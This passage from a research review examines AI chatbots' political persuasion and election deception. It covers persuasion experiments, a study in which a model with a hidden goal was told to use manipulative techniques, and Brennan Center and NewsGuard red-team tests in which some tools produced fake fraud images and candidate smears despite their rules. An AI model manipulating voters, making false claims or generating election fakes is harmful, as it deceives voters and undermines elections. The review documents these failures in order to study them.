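The second experiment, in November 2025, assigned each participant a model that argued against their existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 percent of people, GPT-5 15.6 percent, Gemini 3 14.7 percent and Grok 4 11.8 percent. The estimates were most precise on the minimum wage, where Claude led Grok by 6 points with a standard error of at most about 2, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Claude's lead over GPT-5 on the same issue was 2.2 points, which chance could easily explain.

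Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction to give facts and evidence that had worked so well in Britain. Across all models, it worked no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It appeared to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for instance by calling a state representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with such appeals. But the change in opinion may have led to the appeals, if GPT-5 was more likely to suggest action to people who already seemed convinced.

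A regulator cannot measure the risk from one model and assume that the next will behave the same way. Even the prompt that makes a model most persuasive differs between models, so a test with a single prompt can understate how persuasive a model would be for a campaign that tried several.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who could also hold a conversation, which is a stronger test than comparing them with adverts, which can't reply. British participants discussed one of ten policy positions by text for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

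The human persuaders had strong incentives. In most groups, the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers chose the "selected" members of the public through a tournament of 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and they picked the positions that everyone argued.

| Persuader | Immediate effect, in points out of 100 |
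|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching gave 43 debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI's average.

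The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the unrestricted models produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the models and the coached debaters had the same effect, to within about 1.7 points either way. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

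Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the volume of information accounts for much of the advantage. Across 13 groups of humans and models, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in average persuasiveness. That figure describes groups and is much less useful for predicting which individuals will change their minds. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

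This conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that an instruction to use facts did not help GPT-5. But the number of claims a model makes is different from the instruction it receives. A model may make many claims under a plain prompt, and one that recites statistics may drop appeals that work better. Neither experiment resolves the conflict, because neither varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant.

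Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' sense of having learned something. If voters cannot filter out false claims during a conversation, responsibility for accuracy falls mainly on whoever builds or deploys the model.

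### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded in the three attitude studies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

These results suggest that effects on attitudes fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40 percent of an effect survived each month, about 1 percent would remain after five months, or 0.1 of the original 12.9 points. The actual remainder was far larger. This comparison is rough because the one-month figure comes from a different experiment with other models and issues. Even so, the results imply that a conversation in the last week of a campaign would matter much more on polling day than the same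 conversation months earlier.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A model could produce a 13-point rise by giving people good reasons or by exploiting their weaknesses. The AI company Google DeepMind tried to distinguish between the two in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the company also uses in its safety framework.

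Akbulut and colleagues count influence as manipulation if it gets around a person's scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Manipulation causes what they call process harm even if it fails, because it disregards the person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it changes the person's beliefs or actions to their detriment.

Each kind of harm needs its own measure. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. The researchers looked for eight:

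- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an outside group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An AI judge marked which techniques each reply in the public policy experiments contained. The researchers had checked the judge against crowd-worker and expert ratings of 499 replies. The propensity score is the share of replies that contained at least one technique.

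Efficacy is how far people's beliefs and actions changed. One group talked with a Gemini 3 Pro model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked with the same model, which had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive instead of being told to manipulate. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers recorded whether people's beliefs crossed the midpoint of the scale or became more certain, and whether people would sign a petition or give up part of their payment for a cause.

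Efficacy is reported as an odds ratio. If 30 of 100 people change sides after talking with the model and 20 of 100 after reading the cards, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80, and dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model had the same effect as the cards.

The model used a manipulative technique in 30.3 percent of replies when told to and in 8.8 percent when given only the hidden goal. Each conversation had at least five replies. If techniques occurred independently at the lower rate, about 37 percent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). Techniques probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower.

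On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did. The version instructed to manipulate did no better than the other, although it used manipulative techniques more than three times as often. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since conversations containing them were less likely to end with the participant supporting the model's position. Conversations that maligned an outside group were more likely to. These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to fear because the participant was already unconvinced.

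Measuring only propensity would therefore have made the manipulative version seem far more dangerous to voters' opinions than it was, while measuring only efficacy would have made the two models seem equally harmful, even though one treated people much worse. Efficacy also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy.

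The list of techniques omits false or misleading factual claims, although the researchers' own definition of manipulation covers misrepresented information. In the British experiments, the most persuasive models made many claims, some of them false. A model could mislead voters in this way and still score zero for propensity. An election test should therefore add a fact-check to the eight techniques.

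Researchers should also run the experiment in the country holding the election. Results in India differed from those in the United States or Britain in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model was most effective on financial questions and least effective on health.

### Influence that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, someone told the model which side to take. When a voter asks a chatbot to explain two tax plans, no one has told it to favor either, but its training may still have given it a slant. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that ordinary conversations can shift political views. One is *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024), which examined models' political leanings and their influence on voters. The other is Yousefi and Madsen's *How AI chatbots shape political attitudes when they are not prompted to persuade*. Developers have since replaced the models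 that Potter and colleagues studied, so the results for those particular products are now historical.

A shift in voters' preferences does not by itself show that a chatbot's slant caused it. Suppose a voter learns from a chatbot that her preferred candidate opposes a policy she values, and she likes him less. Her opinion has changed because she knows more, which is what a good source of information should achieve. If more of one candidate's supporters are mistaken about his policies, accurate answers will reduce his support more than his rival's.

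An experiment with three groups can separate the effect of a chatbot's slant from the effect of the information it gives. One group reads the chatbot's usual answer, another reads a balanced answer with the same basic facts, and the last reads something unrelated. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the slant, and the difference between the last two is the effect of learning the facts. The difficult part is writing the balanced answer, because treating the sides equally, being accurate and reflecting public opinion can each require a different text.

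Small effects also take large samples to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, researchers need roughly 16σ²/δ² people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of answers and δ is the difference they want to detect. If the standard deviation is 15 points and the slant shifts the average answer by half a point, each group needs about 14,400 people. An experiment that finds no effect among a few hundred voters therefore does not show that a slant is harmless.

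The experiments on deliberate persuasion provide only indirect evidence. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, all the models were more persuasive when they argued for the more liberal position. Claude, for example, moved 26.2 percent of opponents towards it and 11.8 percent of supporters away from it. The models may argue the liberal side better, but different people heard each argument, and the initial opponents may have been easier to persuade.

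Google DeepMind's milder condition also does not test for unprompted slant. Its model was not instructed to manipulate, but it still had a side to argue for. Unprompted slant could reach more chatbot users than any other kind of influence, and there is much less evidence on it than on deliberate persuasion.

### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do, and changing someone's opinion may not change their vote. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. To count as a signatory, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

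A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second. In the first study, people also gave the organisation behind the petition 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus payment. These effects are at least as large as many that other researchers have found for canvassers and direct messages, although the methods differ widely.

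The conversations that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies. These correlations are weak evidence by themselves because they rest on so few points. With 15 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

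The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Giving information about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to win signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine every strategy raised them by 23.7 points. Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures rose most among those who did.

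A model could therefore affect an election's result without changing anyone's preference, by getting one candidate's supporters to vote. Experiments that measure only opinions would not detect this effect. The effect on voting may differ in size from the effect on signing a petition, because signing takes a few clicks, while voting may take an hour and require registration weeks earlier.

Results for donations were similar. In the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Talking with Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking with a canvasser. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable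 effect on how much they gave.

### When people suspect bias

People may resist a persuader they distrust. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind.

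Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). The strongest warning also lowered the share of participants who abandoned their belief altogether from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

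Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that the warning made them warier. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

In an election, a truthful warning about a slanted chatbot would protect voters, but a politician could use a false warning to discredit a chatbot that gives accurate answers. In this experiment, ChatGPT argued for the economists' consensus, so the warning left people more attached to claims that most economists consider wrong. Even with the warning, ChatGPT's arguments kept most of their persuasive effect.

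Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people that a message came from AI did not make it less persuasive. Disclosure rules that require only the words "made with AI" may therefore inform voters without making them harder to persuade.

### Paid attention and missing opponents

Nearly all these participants were in paid online studies. They had agreed to talk about politics and often had to exchange a minimum number of messages, whereas a voter at home can leave the conversation after one sentence. The 14-minute conversations in the expert comparison are especially hard to reproduce outside a study. The researchers also note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

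Most results also rely on self-reported attitudes, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their answers to match. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that changes reported only to please the researchers would not last for months. That argument is sound for the 1.9 points of the original 12.9-point change that lasted, but it doesn't establish how much of the rest was genuine. The problem affects the comparison between AI and humans less, because participants in both groups had the same reason to please the researchers.

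The experiments also had no opposing campaign. Each participant heard from one persuader, whereas a voter in a real election hears from rival candidates, journalists, friends and family. If both campaigns used equally persuasive models and reached the same people, much of the effect might cancel out. If each model talked mainly to its own side's supporters, it might instead harden their opinions and raise turnout.

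Researchers could test this by giving each participant two conversations, several days apart and in random order, with models arguing for opposing candidates. If the second conversation undid the first, the effects from one-sided experiments would greatly overstate what happens in a contested election. If the first persuader kept an advantage, campaigns would have a reason to reach voters early, despite the rapid fading. Another group could talk with only one model, to represent voters whom only one campaign can afford to reach.

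## Estimates of how persuasion adds up to votes

An experiment measures how far a conversation moves the people who have it, but most voters will never talk to a campaign's chatbot. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paid participants have already received the message, so the effects of about 13 points in laboratory conversations measure only acceptance.

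Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to quantify both steps. To measure acceptance, they ran two survey experiments. In December 2024, 5,198 people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI.

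The next experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It added two issues, the minimum wage and transgender people's access to restrooms. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the adverts did slightly better on one of the two measures.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues then paid to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside the experiment. They divided the cost of each contact by its expected lasting effect. For example, if each conversation costs $3.68 and 5 in 100 people are lastingly persuaded, the cost is about $74 per persuaded voter.

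| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, recruited through a Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, recruited through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat, recruited through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than adverts mainly because the researchers cut the adverts' effect to 1 percent of its size in the study and made no reduction for the chatbot. They cut it because people pay less attention to adverts at home than in a study. The 1 percent figure was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose median estimate was 14 percent. With the median, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost seven to ten times as much.

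Someone who replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention, so a smaller reduction for the chatbot is reasonable. Some reduction is still needed, because the transcripts suggested that people recruited on Meta were less engaged than the paid participants. "Persuaded" also refers to a policy rather than a candidate, and a voter can come to support in-state tuition but still vote for a candidate who opposes it.

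The researchers concluded that the chatbot was limited mainly by how many people it could reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and the chatbot would win about 5,500 votes if it talked to all of them. The Meta advert offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and fewer than 1 percent of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the advert to 130 million adults would win about 57,000 votes.

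The Meta advert wins roughly one vote for every 2,300 people who see it. Under the 1 percent assumption, a YouTube advert wins one for every 2,000 viewers. Adverts scale much better than chatbots only if they work better than assumed in the cost comparison.

### What campaigns did in 2026

The estimate for acceptance is now out of date. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper raised support on the same tuition question by 20.3 points instead of 13. If the same fraction of that effect lasted five weeks, about 8 points would remain, and the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $31 and $47.

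Campaigns also start conversations with voters by text message. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that a person usually writes the first message and a bot takes over when the voter replies. Convos, which sells such a service, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had about half that many by the summer.

Convos has published a case study of its work in the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The Democrat-aligned group Defend Our Courts hired the company, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. The company's bot texted voters the group had identified as undecided and argued for the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more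 than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded.

The reply rate of about 0.9 percent is almost the same as the Meta advert's. The numbers come from the group that paid for the texts, and the case study comes from the company that sold the texts. Taylor won easily, but the figures don't show how much the bot contributed because they include no comparison with similar voters who received no text.

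Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements could be true if each voter received several texts. Texting lets a campaign approach far more voters than the 2025 study did, but the share who engage seems to have stayed low.

Voters also start conversations with general-purpose chatbots, which cost a campaign nothing but give it no direct control over the answers. These conversations are rarely debates. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 88.3 percent of users' political exchanges with AI were for seeking information or for writing and editing, even excluding the most administrative material.

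### From switched votes to a margin

A voter who switches takes one vote from one candidate and gives one to the other, so the margin changes by two:

change in margin = 2 × electorate × share reached × share of those who switch sides

Suppose 1,000,000 people vote, a campaign's chatbot reaches 2 percent of them, and 2 percent of those switch from the opponent to its candidate. That is 400 switches among 20,000 people. Each switch takes a vote from the opponent and gives one to the candidate, so the margin changes by 800 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. At the same switching rate, the campaign would have to reach more than 12.5 percent of voters to overturn a half-point lead. Persuading a supporter to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home changes the margin by only one vote.

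Officials publish the size of the electorate, and a campaign or company can count the people it reaches, though it seldom publishes the number. The switching rate is the weakest input because nobody has measured it for a chatbot in a real election. In the 2024 experiment with US voters, about one in 25 reported a changed voting intention, and about a third of the shift in candidate support lasted a month. Together these results suggest a rate of a little over 1 percent, so 2 percent is plausible for illustration, though perhaps high. In Wisconsin, 2 percent of 10,000 respondents would be 200 people, which would change the margin by 400 votes.

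An opposing campaign reduces the total. If the rival's chatbot reaches 1.5 percent of voters and also switches 2 percent of them, it moves 300 votes the other way. The margin then changes by a net 200 votes, or 0.02 percentage points. The effects cancel completely only when reach multiplied by switching rate is equal on both sides, so a campaign with much more money, or one that starts texting when its rival does not, keeps an advantage.

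A slanted answer in a popular chatbot could matter as much as a campaign's bot, even if it persuades a much smaller share of the people it reaches. If 8 percent of the electorate asks the chatbot about the election and the slant switches the votes of 0.5 percent of them, the margin also changes by 800 votes.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that doubling either factor doubles the effect, but that exposure varies much more. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while few messages are tens of times more persuasive than average. The persuasion experiments fit this pattern, since the AI models had less than three times the effect of randomly chosen members of the public. A regulator with limited resources would therefore learn more from counting the voters who see a product's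 political answers than from ranking models precisely by persuasiveness.

The formula covers only a single contact. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that one advert is a tiny share of the political communication a person encounters in a lifetime. Small effects from single messages could therefore add up to a large one. Someone who consults the same chatbot every week for years might absorb a slant that no 10-minute experiment would detect. But the effects of repeated conversations may not simply add up, because people forget, hear other views and may stop responding to arguments they have heard before.

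### What voters learn from chatbots

Reaching more voters is a benefit if the chatbot leaves them better informed. The 13 percent figure for chatbot use before the 2024 UK election comes from a survey of 2,499 adults just after the vote, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). Only 9 percent named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54 percent for television. Of the people who had used chatbots for political information, 87 percent found them accurate. Forty percent felt that chatbots had some influence on their voting intentions, and most of those said the chatbots had encouraged them to vote.

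Users may be poor judges of accuracy, so the researchers also ran a trial with 1,147 UK residents. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The researchers counted knowledge as improved when belief in the true statements rose relative to belief in the false ones.

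Research increased knowledge by 0.26 on the study's scale. The difference between chatbots and search was close to zero, at 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. But that interval is wider than the range the researchers had defined beforehand as negligible, so a small advantage for either method remains possible. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

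Participants' opinions moved in a progressive direction by about the same amount whether they did their research with chatbots or with search. Without the search group, the researchers might have attributed the shift to the chatbots.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, versions of GPT-4o instructed to persuade or flatter users changed their beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. This does not necessarily contradict the persuasion experiments, because those mostly compared a persuasive chatbot with an unrelated conversation, while here the comparison group also discussed the topic with a chatbot. Participants in this trial were also looking up facts and could steer the conversation themselves.

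In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar result in two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help and about as much as people who used Google.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few issues and older chatbots, most of which could not search the web. Their average is also little evidence about rare, serious errors, such as a wrong voting deadline. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, but one works at Anthropic, which makes one of the chatbots they tested. The result still weakens the claim that replacing search with chatbots must leave voters worse informed.

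A chatbot that uses only official material can sometimes help voters answer questions more accurately than the material itself does. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave about half of 1,463 California voters a chatbot that answered from the state's official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave the rest the guide itself. Chatbot users answered in-depth questions 18 percent more accurately and were about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. A week later, without either tool, the two groups answered equally well. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or on how they voted, but the estimates for vote choice were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

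### Measuring effects on real votes

The BallotBot researchers preregistered their plan before enrolling anyone, which prevented them from choosing the most striking outcome after seeing the data. But they relied on people's own reports about their voting. In the United States, a field experiment can check turnout against public records, which show who voted but not for whom.

Vote Forward, whose volunteers write letters to voters, ran such an experiment in the same kind of race. Its *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that one set of letters raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points in a group where 33 percent would otherwise have voted. Another set, sent to a group whose turnout was already 69 percent, raised it by only 0.1 points, too little to interpret. The experiment was not designed to measure vote choice. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only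 slightly, study finds* reports small turnout gains from text messages too.

Low reply rates make it nearly impossible to measure a texting bot's effect on turnout by messaging a random half of a voter list and comparing turnout in the two halves. If 1 percent reply and the conversation raises their turnout by 2 percentage points, average turnout in the texted half rises by only 0.02 points. Detecting that difference would require about 100 million people in each half, according to the sample-size formula 16σ²/δ² with turnout near 50 percent.

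Researchers could instead wait until a voter replies and then randomly assign that person to the campaign's bot or to a neutral one that only explains how to vote. Every participant would have a conversation, and detecting the same 2-point difference would take about 10,000 people per group. The Wisconsin campaign alone produced half that total. To measure vote choice, researchers would have to survey both groups after the election, and would need more people because many would not answer.

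A staggered product change would suit general-purpose chatbots better, because it could reach a large share of voters at once. For example, a developer that plans to add a prominent link to the official election site in its chatbot could introduce it in randomly chosen counties before the election and in the rest afterwards. If turnout rises from the previous comparable election by 3 percentage points in the early counties and by 2 in the others, the estimated effect is 1 point. Researchers could use official returns to compare changes in the candidates' vote shares in the same way, without asking anyone how they voted.

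Google's switch from written election summaries to lists of links in February 2026 could have provided such a test if the company had switched counties in a random order and published the dates. Even then, the product may place users in the wrong county, and ordinary differences between counties could hide a small effect. A company should not add a slant or withhold a known correction for an experiment. It can ethically vary the timing of a change it expects to help voters, provided it would have had to introduce the change gradually anyway.

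## Deception in real campaigns: safeguard tests and case reports

In the persuasion experiments, the models argued for whichever side the researchers chose. Developers try to stop their public products from endorsing election falsehoods or fabricating evidence to support them, and researchers can test those safeguards directly. Reports of real campaigns show how people used AI and how far the material spread, but seldom whether it changed any votes.

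### Rejecting familiar conspiracy theories

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested both kinds of safeguard between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as voters who believed in election conspiracies, drawing on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They put claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and non-citizen voting to six chatbots and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), written by a member of the team, reports that none of the chatbots endorsed the claims.

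Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, had feared the opposite, because chatbots tend to give in to users who insist. He says in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism and sympathised with their suspicions, but still presented contrary evidence. Norden believes this tone makes a correction more convincing. His study cannot confirm that, because the "believers" were played by researchers, who had no false beliefs to correct.

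The rebuttals also contained many mistakes. A third had a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why one bribed worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A suspicious voter who notices such a mistake may dismiss the rest of the answer.

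Many of the broken links led to Justice Department and federal cybersecurity agency pages that the Trump administration had taken down. A developer can check that a link works but cannot restore the page. Norden sees a harder problem if a once-reliable agency starts publishing falsehoods about elections. Auditors would face this problem too, since they use official sites as their ground truth.

Other tests also found that chatbots usually reject false claims. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time, though Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers to 22 percent of them and Gemini to 18 percent. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

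NewsGuard's regular tests are less reassuring. The ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Product changes since then may explain part of the gap, but the age of the claims probably matters too. Fact-checkers have spent years rebutting the theories in the Brennan study, while the monastery story was about two months old when NPR published its results.

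### Making and recognising fake images

The Brennan researchers also asked AI tools for false evidence of election fraud, and every tool produced some convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Most chatbots refused to help prepare such material in bulk, but Grok complied. As far as the researchers could tell, Grok's published instructions listed forbidden activities but did not mention election disinformation. If so, the failure is easy to trace to Grok's developer, which could have added election disinformation to the list.

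When the researchers showed the fakes to the chatbots, most could not identify them as AI-made, even when the same product had generated them. Some described a fake as a photograph of a real event and credited a real person with taking it. Such an answer is worse than none, because a voter who checks a suspicious picture ends up more confident that it is genuine.

A California law that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires companies to embed data about an image's origin. When the researchers repeated the test after that date, only Gemini had improved, because it read the embedded data. Its answers also included a warning that an image without such data might still be fake. One company's tool may not be able to read another company's data, so a voter may have to know which product made an image to check it.

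By October, image safeguards had weakened in Gemini and Meta AI but tightened in ChatGPT. Ahmed reports that Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and that Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though with some garbled text. ChatGPT now answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoon-style illustrations, and OpenAI had made its faster and slower versions apply the same limits, which they had not done in the spring.

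NewsGuard tested a newer OpenAI product, ChatGPT Images 2.5, that month and got a very different result. It requested compromising pictures of ten Democratic and ten Republican candidates, and the tool complied with 16 of the 20 requests, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One picture showed Ashley Hinson, a Senate candidate in Iowa, at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence that they ever met. With only 20 requests, the true compliance rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent, but even 58 percent is high for images that OpenAI's rules forbid.

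The two tests are compatible because they requested different kinds of images. OpenAI's cartoon rule, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026), covers images that depict election interference or may discourage voting, so it does not cover a picture of a candidate at a party. The weakness was the opposite in 2024, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that monitors online abuse, found that ChatGPT Plus blocked every request for images of candidates, while the four tools it tested were most likely to comply with requests for scenes of fraud (Reuters' *Watchdog Group Says OpenAI and Microsoft AI Tools Can Create Election Misinformation*). Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will stop other kinds of fakes or work in the next version of the product.

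These tests also don't measure how often people use the tools to deceive voters. NewsGuard identified 30 viral falsehoods about the midterms between February and October 2026, and seven of them (23 percent) used AI-made images.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

The clearest case of AI deception in an election is still the calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024. The calls urged Democrats to "save your vote" for the general election, although voting in the primary did not prevent anyone from voting in November. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) reports that a political operative later admitted commissioning them. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1.

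These admissions are stronger evidence of AI's role than any analysis of the audio could be. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges. The case therefore proves who made the calls but doesn't settle whether he committed a crime.

Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, but that doesn't show whether any of the roughly 25,000 voters who received a call stayed home. Researchers could have checked by comparing turnout records for people on the call list with those for similar people who got no call. With 25,000 people in each group, the sample-size formula for turnout experiments implies that they could have detected a drop in turnout of about 1.3 percentage points. The comparison would be less reliable than an experiment because the caller did not choose the phone numbers at random.

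### Romania's annulled vote

The published evidence on Romania's 2024 presidential election concerns a social media campaign much more than AI, although the election is often cited as the first that AI overturned. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent of the vote. Twelve days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

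Intelligence files declassified by Romania's president described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active shortly before the vote, payments to influencers, and cyberattacks on election systems. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The court's ruling cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but it did not identify a particular fake video or AI-written text. The files do not show that such material won Georgescu his votes.

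TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI, but it chooses which existing videos to show people and is not a frontier AI system like ChatGPT or Gemini. If coordinated accounts manipulated it into promoting Georgescu, the remedy is for TikTok to improve how it detects fake engagement and hidden advertising. Safeguards on chatbots or image generators would have made little difference.

The campaign's effect is also uncertain. Officials barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025, and another nationalist, George Simion, won its first round with about 41 percent before losing the run-off. Simion's result suggests that many Romanians wanted a nationalist candidate regardless of what happened on TikTok in November. It cannot show whether Georgescu would have come first without the campaign, because the two votes were six months apart and the annulment came between them.

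### The Talarico video and data voids

In the Talarico case, AI may have been used to make a false video and may then have repeated the video's claim. The video appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

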